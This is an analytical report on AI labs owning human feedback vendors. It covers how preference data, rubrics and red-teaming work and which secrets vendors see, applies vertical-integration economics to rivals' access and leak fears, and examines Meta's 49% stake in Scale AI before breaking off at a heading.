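# When AI labs own their human feedback suppliers: rivals' access, confidentiality and neutral testing

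## What human feedback vendors do and what labs reveal to them

Human feedback vendors, such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor, Turing and Appen, recruit and manage people to write, rate, grade or attack the outputs of AI models for the companies that develop them. Their best-known customers are the frontier labs, which train the most capable general AI models and include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. A lab first trains a model on text from the web and other sources. Then, during post-training, the vendors' workers teach the model to do particular things better, "from generating good code to writing good prose", as the technology news site The Information put it in 2025.

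One vendor often works for several competing labs at once. Mercor's clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). Mercor also hopes to win Chinese model developers as clients, two people with knowledge of the plan told Osawa (*Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*).

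A supplier that serves rival labs knows something about each one's plans, so it matters who owns it. Economists call it vertical integration when a supplier and one of its customers have the same owner. Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI in June 2025 made the subject prominent, and rival labs moved work elsewhere afterward. The risks of such a deal depend on what the work involves and what a lab has to hand over before the supplier can do it.

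### A preference-data job from start to finish

Human feedback vendors commonly sell preference data, records of which of two or more model answers a person judged better. Labs buy these judgments because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't yet write the better one themselves. *Feeding the machine*, an article in The Verge, describes how such data made ChatGPT fluent. Contractors rated chatbot responses, and a second model learned to predict their ratings and then rewarded ChatGPT for responses it predicted people would like. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, about 40 screened contractors wrote ideal responses and ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, according to the university lecture *Preference Annotation & RLHF* (2025).

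Labs seldom publish how they run these jobs now. The most detailed open account comes from the chip maker NVIDIA. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a job that employed more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Nathan Lambert, who commissioned human data while at the AI company Hugging Face, describes the commercial side in the RLHF Book.

After signing a contract, the buyer and vendor agree on long, detailed instructions, and the vendor delivers data in weekly batches. A small contract of about $500,000 might run for six weeks. The buyer often throws out much of the early batches while both sides work out what they want. Vendors have more demand than they can staff, so a lab that wants mathematicians or programmers has to book them weeks ahead.

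Next the buyer supplies prompts and model answers. NVIDIA's team took prompts from real chatbot conversations and had two different models answer each one, drawing on a pool of 17 models whose licenses or contracts allowed commercial use. A lab improving its own model has good reason to avoid such a pool, because models differ in their phrasing and errors, and according to Lambert's RLHF Book, preference data works best when the answers come from the model family being trained. Lambert adds that there is little public documentation of this, though published accounts of early Claude models and Llama 2 fit it. This matters greatly for secrecy, because raters at an outside company have to read the output of a model that the public has not seen.

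Vendors find the raters. For NVIDIA, Scale AI recruited raters for general, science and coding questions, and the firm Translated recruited them for the other languages. Science raters needed a relevant degree and coding raters needed work experience. Fortune (2026) reported that at Mercor, an AI interviews applicants about their field and staff review the result. Entry tests can be strict. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), each rater had to judge 20 practice pairs and match the agreed verdicts at least 80% of the time before starting real work.

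NVIDIA's raters compared two answers and chose one of six verdicts, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie. They could also mark both answers invalid. They justified each choice in a sentence or two, and they could search the web but not consult a language model. Three to five people rated each pair independently.

The next step is to discard unreliable data. NVIDIA's team dropped every pair that any rater had marked invalid. For each other pair, it kept the three ratings that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3. It then averaged the three ratings for each of the roughly 40,000 pairs that remained. Losses at this stage can be heavy even with careful raters. *Omni-Reward* (2025) used a small group of PhD students and still removed 38% of its samples, some because the criteria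 were too vague or too narrow and others because the students could not agree.

Finally the lab trains on what is left. It fits a reward model, the "second model" of the ChatGPT story, usually with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores that the reward model gives to two answers to one prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

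If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A scores two points higher, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted choices fit the raters' actual choices as well as possible. The lab then has its main model produce answers, scores them with the reward model and trains the main model to produce answers that score higher. The raters' judgments, including any faults in them, therefore affect many answers the raters never saw.

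### Other kinds of feedback work

Expert-written answers take more effort because the worker composes the ideal response instead of picking one. The model then learns by imitating it. The vendor needs the prompts and the guideline but doesn't need to see the lab's newest model, and the timing is less tight. According to the RLHF Book, answers from strong AI models have replaced much of this work, except on some of the hardest problems. Where labs still wanted people, a single item could cost up to $100 in mid-2025, Reuters reported in *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), carried by the news site Ada Derana.

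A rubric is a list of criteria for grading answers to a task. Labs want rubrics because software can check whether code runs, but there is no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement. The Verge's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* follows Katya, an out-of-work writer whom Mercor hired to invent chatbot prompts, write ideal responses and explain what made them ideal, which took hours per task. According to the summary of *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, a Conversations with Tyler interview with Mercor's chief executive, labs need rubrics "more than raw text". Foody sells rubrics, but the reasoning doesn't depend on his word, since a lab can reuse one rubric to grade any number of attempts.

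A reinforcement learning (RL) environment is a simulated task, such as a mock-up of office software, that the vendor builds together with an automatic or rubric-based score. The model practises in it by taking many actions in a row, and typically gets its reward only at the end. Human effort goes into designing the task and the scoring, and much less into judging individual answers. Mercor bought Deeptune, which makes such environments, in July 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

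Red-teaming means trying to make a model behave harmfully or fail, so that the developer can find and fix the fault. It produces a collection of attacks that worked. Scale AI has trained thousands of people for red-teaming, according to *Scale AI*, a company profile by Sawhney, Maini and Burch (2025).

Vendors sell these services side by side. Appen's website, *AI Training Data & Human Data for AI Models*, advertises expert feedback, red-teaming, RL environments, benchmarks with questions held back from training, and "independent model evaluation". A customer could in principle buy both the training material for a model and the tests of that model from one firm.

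### What a vendor learns about its customer

The table lists what a vendor gets access to in each kind of job. The last column is inferred from the nature of the work and does not record actual leaks.

| Job | What the vendor handles | What an informed reader could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Answers from the model in training; the rating guideline | Where an unreleased model is weak; how the lab wants it to behave |
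| Expert-written answers | Prompts; the guideline for a good answer | Subjects the lab wants to improve next |
| Rubrics | Tasks and grading criteria | Which professions the lab is aiming at, and what it rewards |
| RL environments | Task designs, tools, scoring rules | Which skills the lab is training into its agents |
| Red-teaming | Access to the model; successful attacks | Safety faults that the lab has not yet fixed |
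| Evaluation | Test questions and results | How the next model compares; what the lab's private tests contain |

Reuters reported that customers often shared proprietary data and prototype products with Scale, and five sources told the agency that Meta's competitors feared exposing their research priorities and road maps. *Meta's Scale stake triggers customer exodus*, a note from the market-research firm Sacra, gives a longer list of what a vendor could see, including prompts for unreleased models, evaluation sets and fine-tuning workflows. Sacra is a secondary source, so its list deserves less weight than the Reuters account. Neither account shows that Scale passed anything on.

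Katya never learned whose model she was training. Her managers spoke only of "the client", according to the longer Chinese text of the article, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). The vendor's management, however, signs the contract, holds the instructions and sees the whole project. Because labs reserve scarce experts weeks ahead, management can also learn about a lab's plans from a sudden request for, say, several hundred tax lawyers, before anyone has written a prompt.

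Knowing about a weakness in one version of a model is of little use to a competitor once the lab has trained the next version, but a guideline or a private test set stays useful for longer.

### Who decides what a label says

The buyer usually sets the standards for rating. NVIDIA's team wrote the guideline for its raters, which included marking down answers in the wrong language and checking whether code had enough comments. The team also decided which ratings to keep. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert says that such instructions at the labs are "normally never seen outside the lab", though the vendor necessarily sees them.

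The vendor recruits raters, trains them, checks their work and commonly sets their pay. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) gathered preferences from 3,603 people in five countries. Its raters worked from exact written instructions, and the vendor set hourly rates between $28 and $90 by education and country. The vendor's workers can also influence the instructions. Scale's self-service product, as Sawhney and colleagues describe it, sends a small trial batch to its workforce, and the customer rewrites unclear instructions after reading the workers' answers and comments.

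Wang and colleagues found a hint that the vendor's part of the work can change the labels themselves. Scale's raters tended to give firm verdicts ("better"), while Translated's raters more often hedged ("slightly better"). The NVIDIA team suspected that Scale had trained its raters, explicitly or not, to judge more strongly. It also suggested that the multilingual prompts, which Translated's raters judged, may have been easier because they came from an older collection, ShareGPT, and so produced answers closer in quality. NVIDIA's previous dataset drew on ShareGPT and showed the same hedging, which favors this second explanation. But the coding prompts also came from ShareGPT, and Scale's raters gave firm verdicts on those, which counts against it.

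Even if the vendor caused the difference, the effect on training would be modest. Most developers reduce each graded rating to "chosen" and "rejected" before they fit the reward model, which removes much of the difference in strength. Some effect would remain, because hedged ratings are more likely to average out to a tie, and NVIDIA's team did not train its reward models on ties.

A lab that owned a vendor could not easily slip its own values into a competitor's model, because the competitor writes the guideline and inspects the batches. It could much more easily assign the competitor weaker raters, put its work later in the queue, or read its guideline. Ownership therefore affects quality and secrecy more directly than it affects the content of the labels. I think some risk to content remains, however. Lambert lists it as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions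 or their own values, and outsiders have almost no way to check whether a finished model reflects the guideline its raters received.

### Forms of integration, and three questions

The simplest way for a lab to take over this work is to buy the vendor, which gives it control of the vendor's staff, schedule and records. An acquisition can also affect customers when the buyer is not a lab. Dina (2026) reported in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’* that Beacon, which bought the red-teaming firm Haize Labs in September 2026, will direct that firm's work at 45 software companies.

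A minority stake gives less control, at least on paper. Meta's 49% stake in Scale entitles it to a share of profits but no vote in running the company. Meta also hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, and The Information treated the whole transaction as a very expensive way to hire him. Fortune (2025) reported that other Scale employees would probably follow. Limits on voting rights do little to keep what these people remember confidential, and a founder knows the company's customers.

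A lab can instead build its own workforce. Mercor's Foody told Reuters in 2025 that many labs wanted in-house labelers to keep their data secure. Mercor stood to gain from this, since it also sold the technology for recruiting them. Sacra's *Human Data Vendors as Infrastructure* suggests that in-house teams suit repetitive work, but that labs still use outside vendors for a second opinion on a model or for kinds of people they do not employ.

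Whichever form it takes, a lab's ownership of a vendor that serves other labs raises three questions:

- Access to labor: can competing labs still get the same raters, at the same price and quality and as promptly as before? The starting point is not equal treatment, since vendors already favor large budgets and famous names.
- Confidentiality: does anything that competing labs disclosed to the vendor reach its owner?
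- Evaluator neutrality: does the vendor, when it tests models, have a financial or organizational reason to favor one developer? Scale publishes rankings of frontier models based on private test sets, so this is a practical matter.

A single deal can affect rivals' access, confidentiality and neutral testing differently. An owner without voting rights may be unable to make the vendor refuse a competitor, but the competitor may still leave because it fears its secrets will leak. Strictly separating customers' data could ease that fear, but customers could still doubt the vendor's model rankings because the owner would profit whenever its own model ranked first.

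## When a supplier owned by one lab would cut off or lose the others

After a lab buys into a human feedback vendor, competing labs can lose the vendor's services in two ways. The vendor may refuse to serve them, charge them more or give them worse work, which economists call input foreclosure. Or the competitors may choose to leave (customer exit). The two can look the same from outside because the rivals' work ends up elsewhere either way. But an owner chooses foreclosure because it is profitable, while customer exit can lose the owner revenue it wanted to keep.

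Competition economists usually examine foreclosure in three steps. They first ask whether the supplier can hurt its owner's rivals, which it can't do if they can easily buy the same thing from someone else. They then ask whether the owner has an incentive to hurt them, meaning that it would gain more from weaker rivals than it would lose in sales to them. Finally, they ask how the deal would affect people who use the final product, who may benefit overall if the merged company saves enough. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, urged regulators to watch AI developers that integrate with their suppliers or with the companies that use their models. Most of the theory relevant to such deals is decades older and starts from an argument that they pose little threat to competition.

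### The Chicago argument and the replies to it

Lawyers and economists of the Chicago school argued that a monopolist gains no extra power by buying one of its customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users will pay at most $100 for a finished product. A monopolist makes an essential input for $30, and many competing firms can turn the input into the product for another $20. The monopolist can charge those firms $80, because competition forces them to sell at cost, and it earns $50 on each unit. If it buys one of the firms and cuts off the rest, it sells the product for $100 at a total cost of $50, and still earns $50. Cutting off the other firms adds nothing to its profit, so if it still wants to merge, it is probably because merging saves money.

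The argument assumes a single supplier, customers who compete away all their profit, and a supplier able to collect the full monopoly price. The feedback market doesn't fit the first two assumptions, because several vendors compete and the labs are few enough that one can profit from another's trouble.

Salop and Scheffman replied in 1983 with the idea of raising rivals' costs. A company gains when its competitors' inputs become more expensive or worse, because the competitors then have to raise prices or lose customers. Unlike a company using predatory pricing, it doesn't have to sell at a loss, and it gains even if every competitor survives.

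Ordover, Saloner and Salop showed in 1990 how a merger can lead a supplier to cut off its new owner's competitor. In their example, suppliers A and B serve two competing manufacturers. Neither supplier can charge much, because the other would undercut it. Then A merges with one manufacturer and stops serving the other, which now has only B to buy from. B raises its price, and the merged company gains from its competitor's higher costs. The cut-off manufacturer may respond by merging with B. Levy, Spiegel and Gilo note in *Partial Vertical Integration, Ownership Structure, and Foreclosure* (2018) that this possibility limits how much the merged company can raise its competitor's costs.

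Hart and Tirole, also in 1990, objected that A would not stick to its refusal to supply the rival. Once B has raised its price, A can profit by undercutting B slightly and serving the rival. Levy and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a refusal is public and irreversible, as it might be if the supplier had to adapt its input to each customer. A feedback vendor has to train raters on each lab's guideline, but that takes only weeks, so the vendor could reverse a refusal fairly soon.

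In Hart and Tirole's theory, a monopoly supplier may be unable to collect its full profit without merging with a customer. If it sells a limited amount to one customer at a high price, it is then tempted to sell more to a second, whose competition reduces what the first can earn. The first customer foresees this and won't pay the high price. If the supplier owns the first customer, extra sales to the second hurt its own business, so it limits them. The merger therefore lets the supplier fully exploit a monopoly it already had.

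Neither theory fits general rating work well, because a lab has many vendors to choose from. The theory of Ordover, Saloner and Salop could fit work that needs scarce expertise. If two vendors had signed up most of the available specialists in some branch of medicine, and a lab bought one vendor, the lab's rivals would have to pay whatever the other vendor charged.

Evidence from other industries is mixed. Studies cited by Levy and colleagues found that American cable systems that owned television networks tended to exclude other companies' networks. Another found that an oil refiner with its own gas stations charged higher wholesale prices in cities where it competed more with independent stations. But shares in the railroad Chicago Northwestern rose on news that made Union Pacific more likely to gain control of it through a partial stake. If investors had expected Union Pacific to make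 the smaller railroad turn away competitors' traffic, the share price should have fallen.

### What a merger can save

When a supplier and its customer each add a profit margin, the final price can be higher than a single owner would choose. Another invented product would sell 100 units if it were free, and one fewer for each dollar added to the price. The only cost is $20 per unit to make the input. A single owner does best by charging $60 and selling 40 units, for a profit of $1,600. If the two companies are separate, the supplier does best by charging $60 for the input, and the manufacturer then does best by charging $80 for the product. They sell 20 units and earn $1,200 between them. A merger would lower the price by a quarter and double sales, so the owners and the buyers would both gain.

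Feedback is somewhat different, because a lab pays for a batch of data once, however many conversations the finished model has. The vendor's markup therefore doesn't feed directly into the price of a conversation, but it does affect how much data the lab buys. A lab that owned its vendor outright would keep ordering labels until the last one was worth only what it cost to produce, so the benefit would be a better model more than a cheaper one. With a 49% stake the effect is weaker, since the lab gets back only 49 cents of each dollar of markup.

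Common ownership can also improve coordination. Researchers and raters can revise an unclear guideline together without renegotiating a contract, and the lab can show the vendor its newest model with less worry. The vendor can build tools that only this lab wants.

These gains come with a drawback, which *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes for a different pair of companies, a model developer and a firm that adapts the model for users. Merging them removes the fee that one pays the other, which encourages more adaptation. But it also commits the merged company to its own model, even if a competitor's later becomes cheaper to adapt. In the paper's analysis, the merger benefits both the companies and users if people learn a lot from working with one model, and it can harm both if people learn little.

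A lab that owns its vendor saves the markup an outside vendor would charge, and its staff and the raters get used to each other. But it may keep using those raters after another vendor has found better ones. Some of that familiarity is probably lost as labs keep moving to new kinds of tasks.

### What it costs to refuse a customer

Whether the owner has an incentive to refuse a rival comes down to a comparison. Refusal pays if

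G > s × m × S

S is the rival's yearly spending with the vendor, m is the fraction of that spending left after the vendor has paid for the work, and s is the owner's share of the vendor's profit. G is the extra profit the owner earns elsewhere because its rival is weaker. Levy and colleagues derive this condition for an owner that controls the supplier, using a single letter for the supplier's loss instead of m × S.

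Google reportedly planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025. If S is that amount and m is, for illustration, 50%, the vendor loses $100 million a year in profit by refusing this customer. A lab that owned the whole vendor would refuse only if it expected to gain more than $100 million from a weaker rival. For a controlling owner with 49% of the profit, the threshold is $49 million.

G is much harder to estimate than the loss. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the rival sells $10 billion of AI services a year, that a fifth of any sales it loses go to the vendor's owner, and that the owner keeps half of those as profit. G is then a tenth of the rival's lost sales. For G to reach $49 million, the rival would have to lose 4.9% of its sales because one vendor turned it away, and for G to reach $100 million, it would have to lose 10%.

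If the rival can move the work to another vendor within weeks, at a similar price and quality, it loses almost nothing, so G is close to zero and refusal only loses the supplier business. A larger number of strong labs also reduces G, because the rival's lost customers spread out among them. Levy and colleagues add that refusal can let the owner's other suppliers charge it more, because their inputs become more valuable to the owner once its rival is weak. The owner usually has such suppliers.

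When raters are scarce, a vendor that turned away one lab could sell the same experts' time to another. If it resold 80% of that time at the same margin, its loss would fall from $100 million to $20 million, and the 49% owner's threshold would fall to $9.8 million. The shortage would also make it harder for the rejected lab to find replacements, which raises G. Refusing a lab therefore makes the most sense for the scarcest experts and the least for general raters.

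### A 49% stake, with control and without it

A smaller owner has more reason to refuse because it bears less of the loss. If G is $70 million, a sole owner keeps serving the rival, because refusal would cost it $100 million. A 49% owner that controlled the supplier's decisions would refuse, because it would gain $70 million and lose only $49 million. The other shareholders would lose $51 million and get nothing in return. Levy and colleagues say that these shareholders in effect subsidize the foreclosure, and conclude that a partial purchase can deserve more concern than a full one.

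The plan costs more if the buyer has to get control from a single large shareholder, such as a founder, who will want compensation for what the refusal would do to their whole holding, including any shares they keep. Small, scattered shareholders can't bargain for this. Strong legal protection for minority shareholders also makes the plan harder to carry out.

All of this assumes that the 49% owner controls the supplier. In *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, Salop and O'Brien (2000) distinguish financial interest from corporate control, because a shareholder can have a large claim on profits but little say in decisions, or the reverse. At listed companies, less than half of the shares can be enough for control. Levy and colleagues calculate from 2015 voting turnout that 41.5% would, on average, secure a majority of the votes cast. Non-voting shares do not give an owner this power,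 however many the owner holds.

Between full control and none, an owner may have some influence. Levy and colleagues represent it by a weight, w, that the supplier's managers give to the owner's overall interests, with the remaining 1 − w going to the supplier's ordinary shareholders. The condition for refusal becomes

G > (1/w + s − 1) × m × S

With full control, w is 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. The table applies this general formula to the same illustrative figures as before, a 49% owner and a $100 million loss.

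| Weight that managers give to the owner's interests | Gain to the owner at which the vendor would refuse the rival |
|---|---|
| 1 (full control) | $49 million |
| 0.66 | about $100 million, the same as for a sole owner |
| 0.5 | $149 million |
| 0.25 | $349 million |
| 0.1 | $949 million |
| 0 (no influence) | never |

A 49% stake is therefore more dangerous than full ownership only if managers give the owner's interests at least about two-thirds of the weight. That much influence seems unlikely without votes, but it is possible, because the owner may also be the vendor's largest customer and managers may hope that it will one day buy the rest of the company. An owner with no influence has a reason to want its rivals to stay, since in this example it collects $49 million a year from one rival's business.

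Economists do not agree on a simple rule for partial stakes. *Foreclosure and Tunneling with Partial Vertical Ownership* finds that a partial owner's incentive to foreclose can be higher than, equal to or lower than a full owner's. Much depends on "tunneling", moving profit out of the partly owned company at the other shareholders' expense, for example by underpaying for what it supplies. An owner that can extract most of the company's profit this way has more to lose when that profit falls, so it behaves more like a full owner.

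In customer foreclosure, a lab moves its own purchases to its vendor so that competing vendors lose business they need. Here, partial ownership weakens the incentive, because the lab bears the whole cost of having fewer suppliers to choose from but receives only its share of what its vendor gains. In Levy and colleagues' model, the strategy works only if a supplier's first customer costs more to serve than its second, so that losing one customer can force the supplier out of the market. Specialized vendors with high fixed costs might be vulnerable. But if other labs leave the acquired vendor at the same time, its competitors may gain more work than they lose.

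### Serving a rival badly

Refusing to serve a rival is conspicuous and gives up the rival's whole payment. A vendor could instead keep the contract and provide worse service by assigning weaker raters or starting later. It would then lose money only if the rival noticed and left. If the chance of that is 10%, the expected cost to a 49% owner in the running example falls from $49 million to $4.9 million.

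Even a modest drop in accuracy can be expensive for the rival. Suppose raters choosing between two answers pick the wrong one at random with probability e. The signal in their labels is proportional to 1 − 2e, so it is strongest when they make no errors and disappears at an error rate of 50%, where their labels are no better than coin tosses. Averaging n labels makes the result clearer in proportion to √n, so overall clarity depends on (1 − 2e) × √n.

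If errors rise from 10% to 20%, the signal falls from 0.8 to 0.6. To learn as much as before, the lab needs about (0.8/0.6)² = 1.78 times as many labels, so if it had been spending $200 million on them, it would now need to spend about $356 million. The error rates are invented, and the formula is an approximation that assumes the answers differ only slightly and mistakes are equally likely in either direction.

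A customer that checks 400 labels whose right answers it knows would notice a change this large. It should find about 40 errors at the old rate and about 80 at the new one, and chance alone would seldom move the count by more than 12. A rise from 10% to 12% would be harder to detect. It adds only about eight errors to the sample, which could easily be chance, yet the customer needs 11% more labels to make up for it. Questions of taste or expert judgment may have no right answers to check against. And if weaker raters share a bias, such as favoring longer answers, buying more of their labels won't remove it.

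Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models this kind of discrimination in another part of the AI industry, where labs sell access to their models to software companies and also compete with them. The lab in this model chooses how fast and reliable a service to give its rivals. It serves them worse than itself if

a × M × k × (1 − k + r) > f × d

The left side is what the lab gains by making rivals' service slightly worse than its own. This gain depends on how much the service matters to the finished product (a), the lab's profit margin (M) and market share (k), and a typical rival's market share (r). The right side is what the lab loses, which is the access fee (f) times the increase (d) in the chance that a rival goes elsewhere or gives up.

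This trade-off resembles the one between G and lost sales in the refusal test, but here the supplier can lower quality gradually and stop before many rivals leave. Besanson assumes a single dominant provider and adds that the incentive weakens where customers can easily switch. Labs can probably replace a group of raters more easily than a software company can rebuild its product around a new AI model, so the danger for feedback work is probably smaller than Besanson's model implies.

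Besanson's argument about a lab that keeps its best model for itself and chosen partners carries over well to feedback vendors. Besanson argues that this advantage lasts longer because competition among ordinary models doesn't reduce it. A vendor could similarly reserve its best experts for its owner. Vendors favor large customers anyway, so if the owner were also the largest customer, nobody would have to order this, and a rival would find it hard to prove that ownership was the cause.

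### Leaving for fear of leaks

A rival may leave even if the vendor treats it exactly as before. A simple model is that a customer leaves if

p × L > c

Here p is the customer's estimate of the probability that something it tells the vendor will reach the owner. L is what the leak would cost the customer, and c is the cost of moving to another vendor, including delays and training new raters. If L is $1 billion and c is $20 million (both invented figures), a perceived risk of just over 2% justifies leaving, so a customer could be right to go even if it thinks a leak is very unlikely. If moving cost $100 million, the risk would have to exceed 10%.

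Strictly, p should be the difference in leak risk between this vendor and the alternative, because an independent vendor can leak too. Good conduct by the vendor does little to lower p in the short run, since a customer often can't tell whether a leak has happened.

The vendor might try to keep the customer by offering a discount. Allain, Chambolle and Rey (2011), in *Vertical Integration, Information and Foreclosure*, show why this can fail. Their model has two suppliers and two competing companies, which can stand for two vendors and two labs. Each lab invests in research that may produce an innovation, and must share the details with a vendor to bring it to market. Then the first lab merges with one of the vendors.

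In an invented example, a lab that alone has an innovation earns $100 million. If both labs have it, competition leaves each with $20 million. If the second lab uses the merged vendor, the first lab has a 50% chance of copying its innovation.

The second lab therefore expects to lose 50% of $80 million, or $40 million, by using the merged vendor. The merged company expects to gain only 50% of $20 million from copying, so it will offer a discount of at most $10 million. That doesn't cover the second lab's expected loss, because copying takes more profit from the lab than it gives the merged company. The independent vendor can now charge $30 million above cost and still win the second lab's business. Before the merger, competition between the vendors kept the fee at cost.

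The fear of leaks thus lets the vendor that stayed independent charge the second lab more. Since the second lab keeps only $70 million of a successful innovation, it invests less in research, and the first lab responds by investing more. Suppose research costs $75 million times the square of the probability of success. The formulas of Allain and colleagues then give each lab a 43% chance of success before the merger. After the merger, the second lab's chance falls to 30% and the first lab's rises to 51%. The chance that both succeed, which is when users benefit most from competition, falls from 19% to 15%. This happens even though nobody copies anything, because the second lab never uses the merged vendor.

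The result depends on how many good alternatives remain. If several equally capable independent vendors compete for the second lab, their competition eliminates the extra fee. Allain and colleagues therefore limit their claim to cases where the merger creates or strengthens market power among the remaining suppliers. The second lab could also merge with the independent vendor, which would restore the balance between the two labs but leave a third lab with no independent vendor. In the feedback market, where labs spread their work over several vendors, higher fees seem most likely for scarce specialists.

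Allain and colleagues also argue that a merged supplier may want to seem untrustworthy. It might deliberately acquire the means to copy its customers' work, because a rival that fears being copied invests less, whereas an independent supplier that did so would only drive customers away. *Vertical Integration as a Source of Hold-up* (2016), by the same three economists, develops the idea with a merged supplier that commits in advance to taking or destroying part of its customer's profit. The other supplier can then take advantage of the rival after it has invested, a problem economists call hold-up. In a laboratory experiment by Allain, Chambolle and colleagues (2017), integration did create hold-up for rivals, though participants also departed from the theory more often when firms were integrated, which the experimenters attributed to limited rationality and social preferences.

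A lab that has paid for a profitable vendor is less likely to frighten customers away deliberately. In the basic model, the suppliers earn nothing before the merger, so the merged company gives up no profit when the rival leaves. In the feedback example, however, the departure of a $200 million customer costs a 49% owner $49 million a year, even if the owner wanted the customer to stay. Refusing to serve the customer would cost the owner the same amount. In both cases, the loss is reduced by whatever the vendor recovers by selling the raters' time to others.

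### What a firewall can change

The obvious remedy is a firewall, meaning rules and technical barriers that keep the owner away from other customers' information. In the exit model, a firewall works if it lowers p far enough. With L at $1 billion and c at $20 million, a customer that puts the risk at 5% will stay only if the firewall brings its estimate down to 2% or less. Because the decision depends on the customer's own estimate, even a firewall that works perfectly won't keep customers who don't trust it.

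Economists disagree about whether firewalls benefit society. *Vertical Integration and R&D Information Flow* (Milliou, 2004) models a merged company that learns about a competitor's research through its supply business. This information raises the merged company's innovation, output and profit and lowers the competitor's. A firewall protects the competitor, but it also deprives the merged company of knowledge it would have used to innovate. In this model, firewalls therefore reduce overall welfare, except when knowledge spreads easily between companies, their products are close substitutes and research is very costly.

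Allain and colleagues explain why they view firewalls more favorably than Milliou does. In Milliou's model, the competitor has no other supplier, so without a firewall it has to keep sharing its information with the merged company. If the competitor can switch suppliers, it leaves when there is no firewall, and the merged company learns nothing from it. Adding a firewall then takes no knowledge away from the merged company and restores the competitor's reason to invest. The feedback market is closer to this second case because labs can usually find another vendor, except perhaps for rare specialists.

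The merged company may still not want an effective firewall, because it profits when a rival worries about leaks. Allain and colleagues expect it to put less effort into building one than an independent supplier would. A firewall can also remove some of the closer coordination that made the vendor worth buying. If the vendor keeps its owner's researchers away from every team that works for a competitor, they lose contact with many of the vendor's best people.

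## Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI and the customers who left

Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025 for about $14.3 billion. Scale was then selling human feedback to Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI as well as to Meta. Within a week of the announcement, news outlets reported that all four of Meta's competitors were leaving Scale or cutting back. Scale spent that week trying to keep them, and there is no sign that it turned any of them away, so this was customer exit rather than input foreclosure. It is less clear how much of the exit the deal caused, because Google and OpenAI had begun moving work to other vendors months earlier.

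### What Meta paid for

On June 8, Fortune (2025) carried a Bloomberg story that Meta and Scale AI were discussing an investment that could exceed $10 billion. Scale confirmed a "significant" investment on June 12 but did not give the amount. SiliconANGLE's *Scale AI CEO Alexandr Wang departs to join Meta* (2025) attributes the figure of $14.3 billion for 49% to two people who spoke to Reuters. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) puts it at around $15 billion in cash, also citing unnamed sources. The lower price values Scale at a little over $29 billion, more than twice its 2024 valuation.

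Most of the money apparently went to Scale's shareholders rather than the company. Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal* describes the payment as a dividend, which let venture funds return cash to their own investors while keeping some of their stake in Scale. Five months later, Scale's finance chief, Dennis Cinelli, said the company had $1 billion on its balance sheet.

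The most reliable source on the deal is Meta's quarterly report for the period to June 2025. In it, Meta confirms that its stake is a non-voting minority and records $13.79 billion of the price as an equity investment, but does not explain in that note what the rest was for. Meta also states that it does not have "significant influence" over Scale's operations. This is Meta's own judgment in unaudited accounts, but misleading investors in a filing carries more legal risk than exaggerating in a press statement.

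Newcomer reported that Meta would transfer its voting rights to Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder, who had not previously had voting control. If that happened, Wang, now a Meta executive, controls Scale even though Meta itself has no vote. Scale's managers would also be much more likely to give Meta's interests heavy weight, and a 49% owner has the most reason to refuse to serve rivals when managers do this. But the report relies on a single anonymous source, who was familiar with the terms and spoke before the deal closed.

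Wang left to run Meta's new superintelligence lab and is now Meta's chief AI officer. About ten of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees went with him, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive. Wang kept a seat on Scale's board, and *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel* (Estrada, 2026) calls him the company's chair.

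### What Scale promised

On June 18, Scale publicly answered its customers' questions in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (Lennon and Levinson, 2025). The company promised that Meta would get no access to Scale's internal systems or customers' confidential information. Meta would buy more from Scale, but under the same protections and restrictions as any other customer. Scale would continue to isolate each customer's data and operations from the rest. Wang would be an outside director with no part in daily management, and would have to keep customers' information confidential and withdraw from matters that posed a conflict of interest.

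Droege published a letter the same day, saying that Scale was "unequivocally, an independent company" and was not winding down. Two weeks later, in response to the fear that Scale would serve Meta first, Droege said in Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025) that Meta had been a customer since 2019 and had "no preferential access" to anything.

These promises create a firewall that protects files and systems reasonably well but does less about what Wang remembers from years of running Scale. The recusal rule is also hard to apply because AI developers supplied most of Scale's revenue, so a director who runs one of the competing labs has a conflict of interest in much of what the board discusses.

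A former Scale employee said that colleagues worried about Meta getting access to past projects, according to a Forbes report relayed by the Vietnamese news site VnExpress. The same report said that most contracts required Scale to delete a customer's data once a project ended. If Scale always did this, it would limit what Meta could find in Scale's records.

A customer that left Scale could protect only its future plans, because Wang and the others who moved to Meta would still know whatever they had already learned about it.

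### Google

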